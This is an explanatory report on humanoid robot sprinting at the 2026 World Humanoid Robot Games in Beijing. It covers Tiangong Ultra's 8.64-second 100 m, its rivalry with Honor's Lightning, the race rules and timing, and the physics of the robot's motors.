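# Tiangong Ultra's 8.64-second 100 metres at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games

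## The Games, the robot and the three runs

Tiangong Ultra is a humanoid robot that runs on two legs, developed by the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, also known as X-Humanoid. On 26 August 2026, in Beijing, it won the 100-metre final for large robots at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in 8.64 seconds. That is 0.94 seconds faster than the human world record of 9.58 seconds, which Usain Bolt set in Berlin in 2009. Just after finishing, the robot ran into a padded barrier behind the line.

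The final was at least the third time in five days that a Tiangong Ultra had beaten Bolt's time. One ran 9.39 seconds in a heat on 22 August, and one ran 8.86 seconds in a semifinal on 25 August. Most of the public evidence about these races comes from Reuters, the Associated Press (AP), Chinese media and a few interviews with one engineer, Jack Guo, who leads the robot's development. The reports disagree in places, including on some of the times.

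### The Games

The World Humanoid Robot Games began in August 2025 with 280 teams. The second edition ran from 22 to 26 August 2026 in Beijing's National Speed Skating Oval, nicknamed the "Ice Ribbon". It drew 666 teams from 16 countries, with 2,056 robots, according to *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record at Beijing games* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne. Jiang and Baptista reported for Reuters that most of the teams were Chinese. Some of the 51 events were sports, such as football, boxing and running, and others imitated jobs in mock factories, restaurants, offices and emergency scenes. The state news agency Xinhua counted 1,301 separate contests in *第二届世界人形机器人运动会｜9.39秒！人形机器人百米成绩超人类世界纪录* (2026).

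Robots taller than 1.4 metres raced in the large-size group, and smaller ones had their own races. Forty teams entered the 100 metres and ran in nine heats, according to 上游新闻's *100米9秒39打破人类纪录！世界人形机器人运动会开幕，宇树预赛小组垫底* (2026), which the Chongqing outlet reprinted from the Shanghai news site The Paper. The heats decided who reached the semifinals on the evening of 25 August, and the final followed a day later. Human operators only gave the start command, according to Yicai Global's *Androids Shatter Human Records at Second Humanoid Robots Olympics in Beijing* (2026). At the first Games, many operators ran alongside their robots, and the robots knocked some of them over.

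Results improved greatly across events. The Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* (2026) gives the winning standing high jump of 2025 as just under 96 centimetres; this year a Tiangong robot jumped 2.88 metres. The best long jump increased from 1.25 metres to more than 7 metres, and the winning 1,500 metres time fell from 6 minutes 34.40 seconds to 2 minutes 21.64 seconds. Tiangong Ultra's sprint was one large improvement among several. An explanation based only on what X-Humanoid did differently would also have to explain why a rival company's robot stayed so close to Tiangong Ultra all week.

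### X-Humanoid and its robot

X-Humanoid was founded in November 2023 and is based in Yizhuang, a high-tech development zone in southeast Beijing. Baptista, who visited the company for Reuters after the Games, names the robot maker UBTech and the technology companies Xiaomi and Baidu among its state-owned and private backers. The shareholder list, which Baptista, Wang and Diviggiano took from the Chinese corporate data provider Qichacha, also includes state-owned enterprises and several investment funds. The company develops hardware, motion-control software and AI for the rest of the industry. It also sells its own robots but has not disclosed how many it has sold.

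It brought four models to the Games and entered them in more than 40 events, according to an interview with Guo in Beijing News (新京报), *开赛两天连超人类纪录！解析天工Ultra如何竞速突围* (2026). (Chinese media use Guo's Chinese name, Guo Yijie.) Two were general-purpose machines for the job-like events. The other two, Tiangong Ultra and the smaller Tiangong Omni, were runners. Guo told Baptista that Ultra began as an experiment in how far the team could push humanoid movement, not as a racing robot.

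Even so, many of its public appearances have been races. In April 2025 it won the world's first half-marathon for humanoid robots, in Beijing, in 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds. Many amateur runners would beat that time, but only six robots finished, according to 李, 陶 and 陈 (2026) in their report on the following year's race for the Chinese-language Global Times. Four months later it won the 100 metres at the first Games. Reuters and the Beijing government both give its time as 21.50 seconds, an official figure that includes a weighting for how the robot was controlled. That figure is better supported than the "over 12 seconds" that Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) gives for the best 100 metres of 2025, without naming the robot or the race.

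In April 2026 Tiangong Ultra ran the half-marathon again, this time fully autonomously, with no human steering or correcting it after the start. It took about 1 hour 15 minutes, averaging about 4.7 metres per second over the 21.1 kilometres. Taken at face value, its earlier time of 21.50 seconds for 100 metres works out to about the same speed, so within eight months the robot could hold its old sprinting pace for more than an hour.

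Lightning, a humanoid from the phone maker Honor, won the 2026 half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The human record was 57 minutes 20 seconds, set by Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda in Lisbon the month before. Lightning was therefore more celebrated than Tiangong Ultra when the Games opened. Since April, Honor had lengthened the robot's legs from 95 to 105 centimetres to give it a longer stride and had cut weight from its structure, according to 凤凰网科技's *荣耀机器人“闪电”百米8.94秒再破人类纪录，“元气仔”包揽小型组前四* (2026), a report from the Chinese portal iFeng that draws on Honor's announcement.

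### The heat of 22 August

Lightning may well have been the first humanoid to run 100 metres faster than Bolt. On the opening day of the Games, before the heat, Chinese media reported that it had run the distance in 9.32 seconds in practice (Majumdar, 2026, *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record*, for the German broadcaster DW). Its peak speed was 14.5 metres per second. It is unclear how Honor timed the practice run.

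Later that day the two robots raced in the same heat. Tiangong Ultra started slowly and fell behind. It caught Lightning only near the finish, winning in 9.39 seconds to Lightning's 9.47. Both times were faster than Bolt's record.

In Global Times' preview of the final, *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026), Guo said that Tiangong Ultra was slower than Lightning off the line and during acceleration but had a higher top speed, so it could close the distance in the second half. He told Baptista in September that the robot's heavier legs hold it back early on, but that it can keep building speed once it is past about 10 metres per second. The robot was also slow to start moving after the signal. Guo estimated that his team had cut roughly half a second from this delay by the semifinal. The robot must therefore have stood still for at least half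 a second in the heat while the clock ran.

A robot from Unitree, China's best-known humanoid maker, ran in the same heat and finished in 12.41 seconds, almost three seconds behind Lightning. Unitree said that evening that it had had too little time and too few of its new robots to prepare properly, had withdrawn from several events, and had put its effort into products for mass production. The company had a bad result to explain, but these priorities are plausible. Three days earlier, its shares had risen more than fivefold on their first day of trading in Shanghai, valuing it at about 50 billion dollars.

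The arena's results board, Xinhua and the Beijing government all listed the winner of the heat as "Tianzhuo Team" rather than Tiangong Ultra. Teams entered under their own names, whatever robot they ran, and 上游新闻 states that Tianzhuo Team's robot was a Tiangong Ultra. The Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026) also lists Tianzhuo Team as the winner of the 1,500 metres, in 2 minutes 21.64 seconds, and Yicai Global credits Tiangong Ultra with the same win and time.

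Global Times reported that Tiangong robots from different teams ran 9.39, 9.34 and 9.32 seconds in the preliminaries. If so, the 9.39 was the first run of the round to beat Bolt's record, but not the fastest. Reuters and AP mention only the 9.39, and 9.32 is also Lightning's practice time, so a mix-up is possible. The 9.34 and 9.32 are best treated as unconfirmed.

### The semifinal of 25 August

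In the three days between the heat and the semifinal, Tiangong Ultra also won the 400 metres, finishing in 38.15 seconds on 23 August. The three other teams in the race had all entered Honor's Lightning robot, and Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) gives their times as 39.45, 39.66 and 40.08 seconds. The 1,500-metre final was on the same day.

Between races, the engineers kept going back to their test site. They had arrived with three running programs, only one of them well proven, and they worked on pushing the faster ones harder and adjusting how the robot navigated and ran. Several times they worked through the night and into the next day before returning to the arena. This damaged some of the robots. Baptista describes machines that stumbled, lost their balance and crashed, and crews that brought out backup robots while others repaired the damaged ones. The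 damage had been worse earlier in development, when "legs broke, waists broke," Guo said.

On the evening of 25 August, Lightning ran first and set a new Games record of 8.94 seconds. Tiangong Ultra broke it later that evening with 8.86 seconds, according to *8.86秒轻松超越博尔特！人形机器人百米竞速再次刷新纪录* (2026) by the Chinese technology news service 快科技. The two robots evidently ran in separate races, because Global Times wrote the next day that they had met only once, on the opening day. The published accounts give no detail of Tiangong Ultra's start beyond Guo's estimate of the time saved. The robot collapsed at the mat behind the finish, and a small fire broke out in its torso. Baptista and colleagues reported that another robot broke apart mid-race in the other semifinal.

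The robot's time fell by 0.53 seconds between the heat and the semifinal. If about 0.5 seconds of that was Guo's half second, gained by reacting sooner to the signal, the robot was running hardly any faster than before, even though the team had switched to a different program.

Lightning's time also fell by exactly 0.53 seconds, from 9.47 to 8.94, which complicates this account. Honor may have made gains of its own, and the match to the hundredth is surely luck. But something common to both robots may also have changed between the two rounds, such as how the start signal reached them, though no source reports such a change. Guo is the person best placed to estimate the figure, but the estimate credits Guo's own work.

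This round was a semifinal, although Global Times calls it a "repechage", which is a second chance for competitors who lost in an earlier round. The schedule uses the Chinese word *fusai*, meaning the round between the heats and the final, and the teams in it had qualified on their heat results. The time was probably 8.86 seconds, as Reuters, AP and Global Times all report. 第一财经's *8.64秒！机器人再破百米纪录* (2026), a news flash that relays the state broadcaster CCTV, gives it as 8.85.

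### The final of 26 August

On the morning of the final, the team was still testing a newly trained running program. It worked repeatedly in trials, then failed on the competition track. Robots of the same design also behaved differently, which made it hard to know whether a setting that suited one would suit another. Guo was uneasy going into the evening. He told Baptista that he relaxed only when the robot had started smoothly and was past 50 metres.

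Five teams lined up. Photo captions in *8秒64，机器人“百米飞人赛”实现突破* (2026), a Xinhua report republished by the Beijing news site 千龙网, name them from left to right as Feileishen, Tianxiao, Tianjiao, Jinghong Power and Fenghuo Shandian. Tianjiao's robot, a Tiangong Ultra, won. It reacted to the signal faster than in the earlier rounds and again made up ground late. Baptista calls its overtaking this time "more decisive".

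A China News Service report in 中华网's *天工UItra机器人8.64秒夺冠 刷新纪录夺魁* (2026) gives the medal times as 8.64 seconds for the winner, 8.65 for Tianxiao Team and 8.83 for Fenghuo Shandian Team. At first sight, these times do not fit a decisive overtake, because the winning margin of a hundredth of a second equals between 12 and 17 centimetres, depending on the robot's speed at the line.

The robot it overtook was probably Lightning, which probably came third. Fenghuo Shandian Team ran 9.47 seconds in the opening heat, the same time Reuters gives for Lightning, and *shandian* is Chinese for "lightning". If the team used the same robot in the final, the two rivals compare as follows.

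| Round | Tiangong Ultra | Lightning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, 22 August (same race) | 9.39 s | 9.47 s | 0.08 s |
| Semifinals, 25 August (separate races) | 8.86 s | 8.94 s | 0.08 s |
| Final, 26 August (same race) | 8.64 s | 8.83 s | 0.19 s |

On this reading, the lead over Lightning more than doubled in the final, to about two or three metres. Tiangong Ultra took another 0.22 seconds off its time in a single day, while Lightning improved by 0.11. Guo said that after the semifinal the team had shifted its focus from the start to outright speed. The result is consistent with that, but the reaction was also quicker in the final, so some of the 0.22 seconds may again have come from the start.

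None of the reports identifies the robot that finished second for Tianxiao Team, but there are hints that it was another Tiangong Ultra. Several teams had entered Tiangong robots in the preliminaries. The names Tianjiao, Tianxiao and Tianzhuo all begin with the same character as Tiangong, and the robots of Tianjiao and Tianxiao wore the consecutive numbers 016 and 017 in the final. These hints are not proof, but if the second robot was a Tiangong Ultra, the closest race of the Games was between two copies of one robot, and the second copy also ran almost a second faster than Bolt. That would be better evidence of a repeatable performance than the winning time alone. Jinghong Power and Feileishen took the last two places, but the reports of the final do not include their times. Jinghong Power had used a Lightning in the 400 metres.

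The Associated Press first reported the winning time as 8.84 seconds, then corrected it to 8.64, with a note at the end of *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). Reuters, Xinhua and the Beijing government all give the time as 8.64, and 8.84 would have been slower than the third-place robot's time.

### One model, several machines

It seems unlikely that one robot ran all three times of 9.39, 8.86 and 8.64 seconds, though X-Humanoid has not said either way. Associated Press states that the same humanoid robot model set all three, but X-Humanoid has built a number of copies of that model, and the same article attributes the 9.39 to "another" robot. The crashes, repairs and backup robots also make a single robot less likely. The team names suggest different machines too, since Tianzhuo Team won the heat and Tianjiao Team won the final. The reports that name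 Tiangong Ultra in the semifinal do not say which team it ran for.

The software changed as well: the robot ran on a different program in each round. Over those five days, the engineers improved the design and how they prepared it, much as a racing team uses spare cars, overnight rebuilds and new settings between sessions. Because of these changes, the three times cannot show how much any one machine's results would vary if it ran the same program repeatedly. Guo's complaint about differences between individual robots suggests that the variation was large enough to worry him.

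As of early December 2026, no faster 100 metres by a humanoid robot has come to light since the final, so 8.64 seconds appears to remain the fastest time. When Reuters visited in September, Guo said he wanted "to turn high performance into high reliability and high usability".

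## Race rules, track and timing

Tiangong Ultra's 8.64 seconds is the time from the starting signal to when the robot's torso reached the finish line, including any time it stood still. The organisers had adjusted the robot's winning time the year before, so this figure may also be adjusted and needs checking against the measured time.

*2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则* (World Humanoid Robot Games Organizing Committee, 2025), the rulebook for the first Games, describes the track, start and finish in detail. According to *Intl robot games eye industrial adoption* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), the organisers issued a new Competition Guide for 2026 and released detailed rules for the newly added events on 12 June. Official announcements give the main changes to the 100 metres, but some of the smaller 2025 rules may no longer have applied when Tiangong Ultra ran.

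### The track

The 2025 races took place on an indoor oval with a synthetic surface and nine lanes, each 1.22 metres wide. Robots ran in lanes 2, 4, 6 and 8, with the odd-numbered lanes left empty as buffers. Remote operators had to stay within three-metre-wide strips along the inside and outside of the oval. The straight was 110.43 metres long. If the 2026 track had the same dimensions, a 100-metre race left only about ten metres of straight for both the space behind the start line and the run-off area.

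The organisers must have changed the four-lane plan for 2026, because the Xinhua photo captions on 千龙网 name five teams side by side in the final. The heats also suggest a change. In 2025, 90 robots ran in 23 groups, which fits four to a race, but the 2026 event had 40 teams in nine heats, and nine heats of four would hold only 36. Five robots can run in nine lanes with an empty lane between neighbours if they use the odd-numbered lanes, so the organisers may have switched to those from the even-numbered lanes.

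The buffers were useful because a robot that steered poorly could step out of its lane on the straight without penalty, unless it disturbed another robot. Each disturbance brought a five-second penalty. If a robot fell, its crew could ask the referee for permission to go in and stand it up, but the clock kept running.

### The start and the finish

Robots start from a standing position. Under the 2025 rules, a robot that lifted a foot between the "on your marks" command and the gun got a yellow card and a two-second penalty. That was a moderate punishment when the winner took more than 20 seconds. In the 2026 final it would have turned 8.64 seconds into 10.64 and probably put the winner last, since all five finalists ran under 9.58 seconds according to 相 (2026), in *Autonomous athletes*, an article for the magazine Beijing Review. (Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of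 Technology, counts only two robots that beat Bolt's time. That may mean two models, Tiangong Ultra and Lightning.)

A human sprinter's reaction time runs from the gun to the athlete's own first push. Bolt's was 0.146 seconds in Berlin, according to the Reuters analysis in AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026). A robot's delay is harder to interpret, because under the 2025 rules even a fully autonomous robot did not have to detect the gun. An operator sent it a command to start. Its official time was therefore a sum:

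official time = operator's reaction + transmission of the command + robot's response + running time

People usually take about 0.15 to 0.3 seconds to press a button after hearing a sound. The command then had to reach the robot over a network that each team supplied, and the robot's software had to act on it. Yicai Global reported that operators only gave the start command, which suggests that the arrangement was the same in 2026.

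This makes it hard to say who or what caused the delay in the 22 August heat, when Tiangong Ultra stood still for almost a second. Reuters wrote that the robot had apparently failed to register the signal, which could mean a late press, a lost message or slow software. The half second that Guo's team later saved could also have come from any of these.

An operator could also anticipate the gun when pressing the trigger. The 2025 rules penalise a robot if its foot leaves the ground before the gun, but they set no minimum reaction time. If an operator pressed slightly early and the robot moved just after the gun, referees would have had little basis for a penalty. No report suggests that anyone tried this.

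The clock stops when any part of the torso reaches the finish line. The head, neck, arms and legs do not count, so a robot gains nothing by stretching out an arm but can gain a little by leaning forward.

### Bodies and backup machines

The 2025 rulebook requires robots to have a torso, upper limbs and two feet. With the robot at full stretch, the distance from its "effective centre of gravity" to the soles of its feet must be between 40 and 70 percent of its height. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that is 68 centimetres to 1.19 metres. The upper limit rules out a small body on very long, heavy legs only in extreme cases, and a builder can change a robot's legs considerably while staying within the range.

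Honor lengthened Lightning's legs by ten centimetres between April and August. Marathon Handbook's *Humanoid Robot Runs 9.39, Beating Usain Bolt’s 100m World Record by 0.19* objects that human running has rules on shoe thickness, while no equivalent rule covers a machine whose proportions can change between competitions. The 2025 limit on proportions is so loose that the objection mostly stands. The rulebook sets no limit on a sprinter's weight or motor power, and it bans springs and launching devices only in the jumping events. A robot must carry its own power source and may not trail cables. Roberts lists both requirements, along with having a torso, arms and legs, among the rules of the 2026 Games.

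Teams could develop, buy or rent their robots, which explains how several came to run the same model. Each team could enter one robot per individual event and use different robots in different events, but "robot swapping during a single event is not allowed", according to *World Humanoid Robot Games Are Coming!*, an English notice from the Beijing Municipal Government about the 2025 Games.

It is unclear how this rule fits with the backup machines in Baptista's account of 2026. If the ban still applied and covered the heats, semifinals and final as one event, a team could not have raced one robot on Saturday and its spare on Wednesday. But the backups may have run only in testing, where Baptista places most of the crashes, or the organisers may have relaxed the rule.

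Different teams won the heat and the final, so the winning machine could change between them without any team swapping robots. Each team was limited to one robot, but X-Humanoid had more than one team. *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) lists two of the company's teams among the three medallists in the 400-metre obstacle race. A developer with several teams could therefore try several copies of its robot in the same event without breaking the rule.

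### Full autonomy

In 2025, each team chose between remote control and full autonomy before the race and could not switch during it. Partly autonomous robots counted as remote-controlled.

An X-Humanoid representative explained the difference between remote-controlled and autonomous running in Huanqiu's *人形机器人,更快更高更强*, a People's Daily article about the 2025 race. Under remote control, a human operator perceives the surroundings, plans the path and helps with balance. An autonomous robot has to do all of this itself and cope with anything unexpected. On a straight track with painted lines, much of the extra work is staying in the lane. Yu's *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing* (2025) reports that Tiangong Ultra kept to its lane in 2025 using its own cameras and lane-keeping methods from research on self-driving cars. Teams could not place markers on the track to help.

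The organisers made autonomy compulsory in the flat 100 metres for 2026. CGTN reported that the race would be fully autonomous for the first time, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games to Run in Beijing in August!* (2026), published on 2 June, described it as a competition "for fully autonomous robots only".

The Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026), published a week before the opening, states that all track events require full autonomy "except for the 100m and 400m hurdle races". The wording is ambiguous, but the exemption almost certainly covers two obstacle races, one over 100 metres and one over 400, and not the flat 100 metres, which the two earlier announcements had said must be run autonomously. The 2025 programme included a 100-metre obstacle course, and the 400-metre version took place on 24 August 2026. The page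 is loosely worded elsewhere too, stating that the organisers had removed the preliminary rounds but then listing 100-metre preliminaries for the opening night.

According to the same page, the time limit for the 100 metres fell from three minutes to one, for the 400 metres from 15 minutes to five, and for the 1,500 metres from 40 minutes to 15. A robot can still meet the new 100-metre limit at a brisk walk of about 1.7 metres per second. The organisers also appointed 223 referees, about 100 more than in 2025.

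How those referees checked for autonomy is less clear. The 2025 rules let a robot keep a network connection during the race and describe no test for whether someone is using it to steer. Baptista also describes the 2026 robot in slightly weaker terms than the official rule, saying its controller let it sprint "without an operator directing every step". Still, there is no report of an operator correcting Tiangong Ultra mid-race, and a person would have had little time to help in under nine seconds.

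### The 2025 result on the clock

When remote-controlled and autonomous robots raced together in 2025, the organisers multiplied each robot's time by an autonomy coefficient of 1 for remote-controlled robots or 0.8 for autonomous ones. An autonomous robot could take 25 percent longer than a remote-controlled one and still tie with it. Without such a factor, few teams would have had a reason to risk autonomy. The Robot Report pointed out that the field would probably have been smaller if the organisers had admitted only autonomous robots.

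Two remote-controlled Unitree H1 robots and two autonomous Tiangong Ultras reached the final. Yu gives the official time of one Tiangong Ultra and the times of both H1s:

| Robot | Control | Time on the clock | Coefficient | Official time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra | Autonomous | about 26.9 s | 0.8 | 21.50 s |
| Unitree H1 | Remote | 22.08 s | 1 | 22.08 s |
| Unitree H1 | Remote | 24.53 s | 1 | 24.53 s |

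Tiangong Ultra's 26.9 seconds is calculated by dividing 21.50 by 0.8, and it fits the accounts of the race. Huanqiu reports that an H1 crossed the line first, and The Robot Report says the winner crossed it third. At its average speed, Tiangong Ultra would still have been about 18 metres from the line when the first H1 finished. It needed to finish within 27.6 seconds to win, and had about 0.7 seconds to spare.

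The correction makes the improvement since 2025 larger. Beijing Review compares 8.64 seconds directly with 21.50 and puts the difference at nearly 13 seconds, but the difference in measured running time was about 18 seconds. The robot's average speed slightly more than tripled, from 3.7 to 11.6 metres per second. Its 2025 sprint was slower than the 4.7 metres per second it averaged over the half-marathon in April 2026.

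The fastest time improved less than Tiangong Ultra's own, because Tiangong Ultra was not the fastest humanoid in 2025. Yu reports that the H1s ran the semifinals in nearly 20 seconds that year. By 2026, the fastest time had fallen by a factor of about 2.3, but the H1s had human operators, unlike the 2026 robots.

The "over 12 seconds" that Global Times gives as the best time of 2025 appears to be a difference misreported as a time, since 21.50 minus 8.64 is 12.86 seconds.

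### Whether 8.64 seconds is a raw time

If the organisers had applied the 0.8 factor again in 2026, the winning time of 8.64 seconds would mean an actual running time of 10.80 seconds. The heat and semifinal runs would have taken about 11.7 and 11.1 seconds, and Tiangong Ultra would not have run faster than Bolt in any of the three races.

The 2026 Competition Guide reportedly still includes a coefficient, and in job-like events that allow remote control, a remote-controlled robot gets half the points of an autonomous one. None of the official announcements about the final describes 8.64 seconds as an unadjusted time. Humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra runs 100 meters in 8.86 seconds in Beijing* notes that Reuters had not specified the robot's level of autonomy in the semifinal or how officials timed the run.

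However, the entry rule removed the reason for adjusting times. The coefficient exists to compare robots under different kinds of control. In a race for autonomous robots, it would multiply every robot's time by the same number and leave the order unchanged. For the April 2026 half-marathon, where autonomous and remote-controlled robots shared a course, the organisers planned a mixed timing method, according to the Beijing Municipal Government (2025). This is a good but not conclusive argument that the 100 metres times were not adjusted, since organisers sometimes keep rules that no longer have any effect.

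Lightning's 9.47 seconds in the heat is much more likely to be an unadjusted time than an adjusted one. The robot ran 9.32 seconds in practice, where no coefficient would have applied. If 9.47 were an adjusted time, its actual time in the heat would have been 11.84 seconds, about two and a half seconds slower than in practice.

The 8.64 seconds is almost certainly the unadjusted clock time, and the best evidence is the race video. Reuters reviewed footage of the 9.39-second heat closely enough to count more than 50 steps and notice a wait of almost a second at the start. If 9.39 were an adjusted time, the run would have lasted 11.7 seconds, and a reviewer would be unlikely to miss the extra 2.3 seconds. Reuters reviewed the heat, not the final, and does not say that it timed the whole run. But it treats the official times as real durations throughout, and it converts the 8.64 seconds into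 an average speed of almost 42 kilometres per hour. Anyone with a recording and a stopwatch could have exposed a discrepancy of more than two seconds, and no such complaint has come to light.

### The timing equipment

The organisers have not publicly explained whether they timed the races with a photo-finish camera, a light beam or something else, how the gun started the clock, or how they rounded the times. Rounding might explain the two versions of the semifinal time, since 8.855 seconds becomes 8.85 if officials drop the last digit and 8.86 if they round up, as they do in human athletics. A mistake in CCTV's news flash, which gave the time as 8.85, is at least as likely.

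Broadcast video at 50 frames per second is too coarse to confirm the hundredth of a second between first and second place in the final, because a robot moving at 11.6 metres per second covers 23 centimetres between frames. It is easily fine enough to distinguish 8.64 seconds from 9.58.

The robot's 8.64 seconds in the final would still be well under Bolt's 9.58 after the standard correction for hand timing. Statisticians in human athletics conventionally add 0.24 seconds to a hand-timed 100 metres, because a person starts the watch late, which would make the time 8.88. A small error in the track's length would also matter little, since at the robot's average speed the course would have had to be almost 11 metres short to account for the whole margin. The heat, which was the first run to beat Bolt's time, depends more on accurate timing, because the same correction would raise its 9.39 seconds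 to 9.63. Nothing suggests that officials timed the races by hand, and electronic timing seems likely at an event that lists results to the hundredth.

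## The robot's body and motors

The Tiangong Ultra that raced in August 2026 weighs 75 kilograms and can exceed 17 metres per second, according to Baptista's interview with Guo. According to the Beijing government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025), the robot was about 1.8 metres tall and weighed about 55 kilograms when it won its first half-marathon in April 2025. Its top speed then was 12 kilometres per hour, or 3.3 metres per second, about a fifth of the 2026 figure.

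Guo has not explained how the team measured 17 metres per second, but the figure is compatible with the final. If the robot stood still for 0.3 seconds, accelerated evenly to 17 metres per second and then held that speed, it would have needed to accelerate at 3.5 metres per second squared, reaching top speed about 42 metres into the race, to finish in 8.64 seconds. A top speed of 14 metres per second would also fit if the robot accelerated at 5.8 metres per second squared, so the race time alone does not confirm Guo's figure. But Guo says the robot accelerates slowly, which makes the higher top speed more likely.

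### Changes since 2025

X-Humanoid has released only scattered details of the 2026 machine.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | about 1.8 m | no new figure |
| Weight | about 55 kg | 75 kg |
| Top speed | 3.3 m/s (April) | over 17 m/s |
| Joint torque | 300 Nm | higher, no figure |
| Battery | no figure | high discharge rate, capacity and voltage undisclosed |

The company has not disclosed the new robot's leg length, number of joints, gear ratios or cooling system either. In August 2026, 快科技 still listed it at 1.8 metres and 55 kilograms, but these match the 2025 figures and probably come from an old data sheet. The 75-kilogram figure is more credible because Baptista visited the workshop and interviewed the lead engineer. It is also a normal weight for a robot of this size. Zhejiang University and JingShi Technology launched a humanoid called Bolt in February 2026. It is 1.75 metres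 tall and also weighs 75 kilograms, according to China Daily's *World's fastest humanoid robot unveiled, given Usain Bolt namesake* (2026). Its peak speed was 10 metres per second, which its developers called the fastest of any full-size humanoid at the time.

Guo told Reuters, in the analysis that AsiaOne carried, that the team had redesigned parts of the torso and waist to cut weight and reduce the effort of moving the body during a run. The robot also got better motors and a wider range of movement. Tang Jian, X-Humanoid's chief technology officer, said in Phoenix TV's *天工机器人百米赛是如何跑出8.86秒的？* (2026) that the joints produce more torque and turn faster, that the heavier joints sit higher on the body, and that the new battery can release a large current at once. Tang said in Beijing News's *具身进化论* (2026) that X-Humanoid had developed all the joints itself and used materials such as aluminium-magnesium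 alloy.

Tang also said that the lighter design had reduced the robot's total weight, which seems to conflict with the extra 20 kilograms. Perhaps Tang was comparing it with a heavier version from between the two Games. Larger motors and a larger battery may also have added more weight than the engineers saved elsewhere.

The only torque figures come from Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at X-Humanoid, in Cover News's *百米8.86秒！机器人运动会何以跑出新极限？* (2026). Torque is turning force, and one newton-metre (Nm) is the torque of a one-newton force pushing at right angles at the end of a one-metre lever. Han said that the team's 1.8-metre robot, evidently Tiangong Ultra, had used 300 Nm joints in 2025. He said that 800 Nm joints were now common in the industry, but did not say that Tiangong Ultra has them.

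X-Humanoid's engineers also say that the joints have enough torque for a small electric car. Beijing News's *机器人中短跑成绩一年内全面超越人类，背后发生了什么？* (2026) credits the remark to Han, and Cover News credits it to Guo. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds. A small electric car's motor produces about 100 Nm before the car's gears multiply it, whereas a robot joint's torque is normally quoted after its gearbox. A gearbox can turn almost any motor's output into a large torque if the joint may turn slowly, but a sprinter's joints have to turn fast.

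### Torque, speed and gearing

An electric motor also works as a generator while it turns. The faster it spins, the more voltage it produces against the battery's, so less current flows and the torque falls. At the no-load speed, the two voltages almost cancel and the motor can only just keep itself turning. In the simplest model, torque falls in a straight line:

torque = peak torque × (1 − joint speed ÷ no-load speed)

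In real joints, the electronics cap the current at low speed, so torque stays flat at first and then falls more steeply than the straight line, which therefore tends to understate torque at medium speeds. Near the no-load speed, torque is almost zero on both curves.

A gearbox trades speed for torque. If the motor turns 20 times for each turn of the joint, the joint gets 20 times the motor's torque, minus friction, and a twentieth of its speed. Power is torque times speed, so the gearbox adds no power. In CCTV's *轻量化设计+运动算法迭代* (2025), X-Humanoid's head of joints, Zhang Weining, showed a gearbox that multiplies torque 20-fold, from Tiangong 2.0, a general-purpose sister model of Ultra.

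Zhang's team had also added windings to the motor to make it stronger. More turns of wire give more torque per ampere, but they raise the opposing voltage at any given speed, which lowers the motor's no-load speed on the same battery. To increase both torque and speed, as Guo and Tang say they did, engineers need a higher voltage, more current or a bigger motor.

### Joint speeds at 17 metres per second

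The Chinese company Noetix Robotics has published the kind of motor data that X-Humanoid has not. *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.8-metre humanoid with 17 joints. Its leg-joint motors have a peak torque of 330 Nm and a no-load speed of 19.15 radians per second, or about three full turns per second. Tiangong Ultra's joints had a similar peak torque in 2025, so this robot is a useful stand-in for it.

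While a foot is on the ground, the hip passes over it at running speed. If the leg is straight and only the hip joint turns, the joint speed at the moment the leg is vertical is:

joint speed = running speed ÷ leg length

Tiangong Ultra's leg length is unknown, so this estimate assumes 0.9 metres, which is between the 1.05 metres of Lightning's legs and the 0.85 metres that Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026) gives for a new Unitree robot. At 17 metres per second, a 0.9-metre leg has to turn at 18.9 radians per second, or 98.6 percent of the Noetix motor's no-load speed. At that speed, the motor would have about 4.5 Nm of its 330 Nm of torque left, too little to drive a 75-kilogram robot forward.

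The table shows what different changes would do for the torque at the hip, using the straight-line model.

| Change | Peak torque | No-load speed | Hip speed at 17 m/s | Torque left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 330 Nm | 19.15 rad/s | 18.9 rad/s | 4.5 Nm |
| Stronger motor, same no-load speed | 800 Nm | 19.15 rad/s | 18.9 rad/s | 11 Nm |
| Half the gear ratio | 165 Nm | 38.3 rad/s | 18.9 rad/s | 84 Nm |
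| Knee bends at 10 rad/s | 330 Nm | 19.15 rad/s | 13.9 rad/s | 91 Nm |
| Faster motor, same peak torque | 330 Nm | 30 rad/s | 18.9 rad/s | 122 Nm |

Raising the torque to Han's 800 Nm has almost no effect on its own. Halving the gear ratio helps much more and is close to the best that gearing can do, though it also halves the torque available from rest. A motor of this kind delivers its maximum power, here about 1.6 kilowatts, at half its no-load speed, and changing the gears cannot raise that maximum.

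Bending the knee also helps sweep the foot backwards. With 45 centimetres between knee and ground, a knee that bends at 10 radians per second adds 4.5 metres per second, so the hip has to supply only the remaining 12.5. But the knee cannot keep bending the whole time the foot is on the ground, because bending also lowers the body, which the leg has to hold up. When the knee straightens again to push off, the hip has to turn faster to compensate.

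In practice, a robot reaches its torque limits long before its motors reach their no-load speed. A 60-kilogram version of the Noetix robot ran 100 metres in 14 seconds, averaging 7.14 metres per second. With a 0.9-metre leg, the hip would have turned at only about 8 radians per second, well under half its no-load speed. Yet Huang and colleagues report that at the highest speed they tested on hardware, the hips and knees were already at about 99 percent of their torque limits and the ankles at about 90 percent. The motors have to support the body during short ground contacts and swing each leg forward and back. When the researchers relaxed the torque limits in simulation, the robot ran faster.

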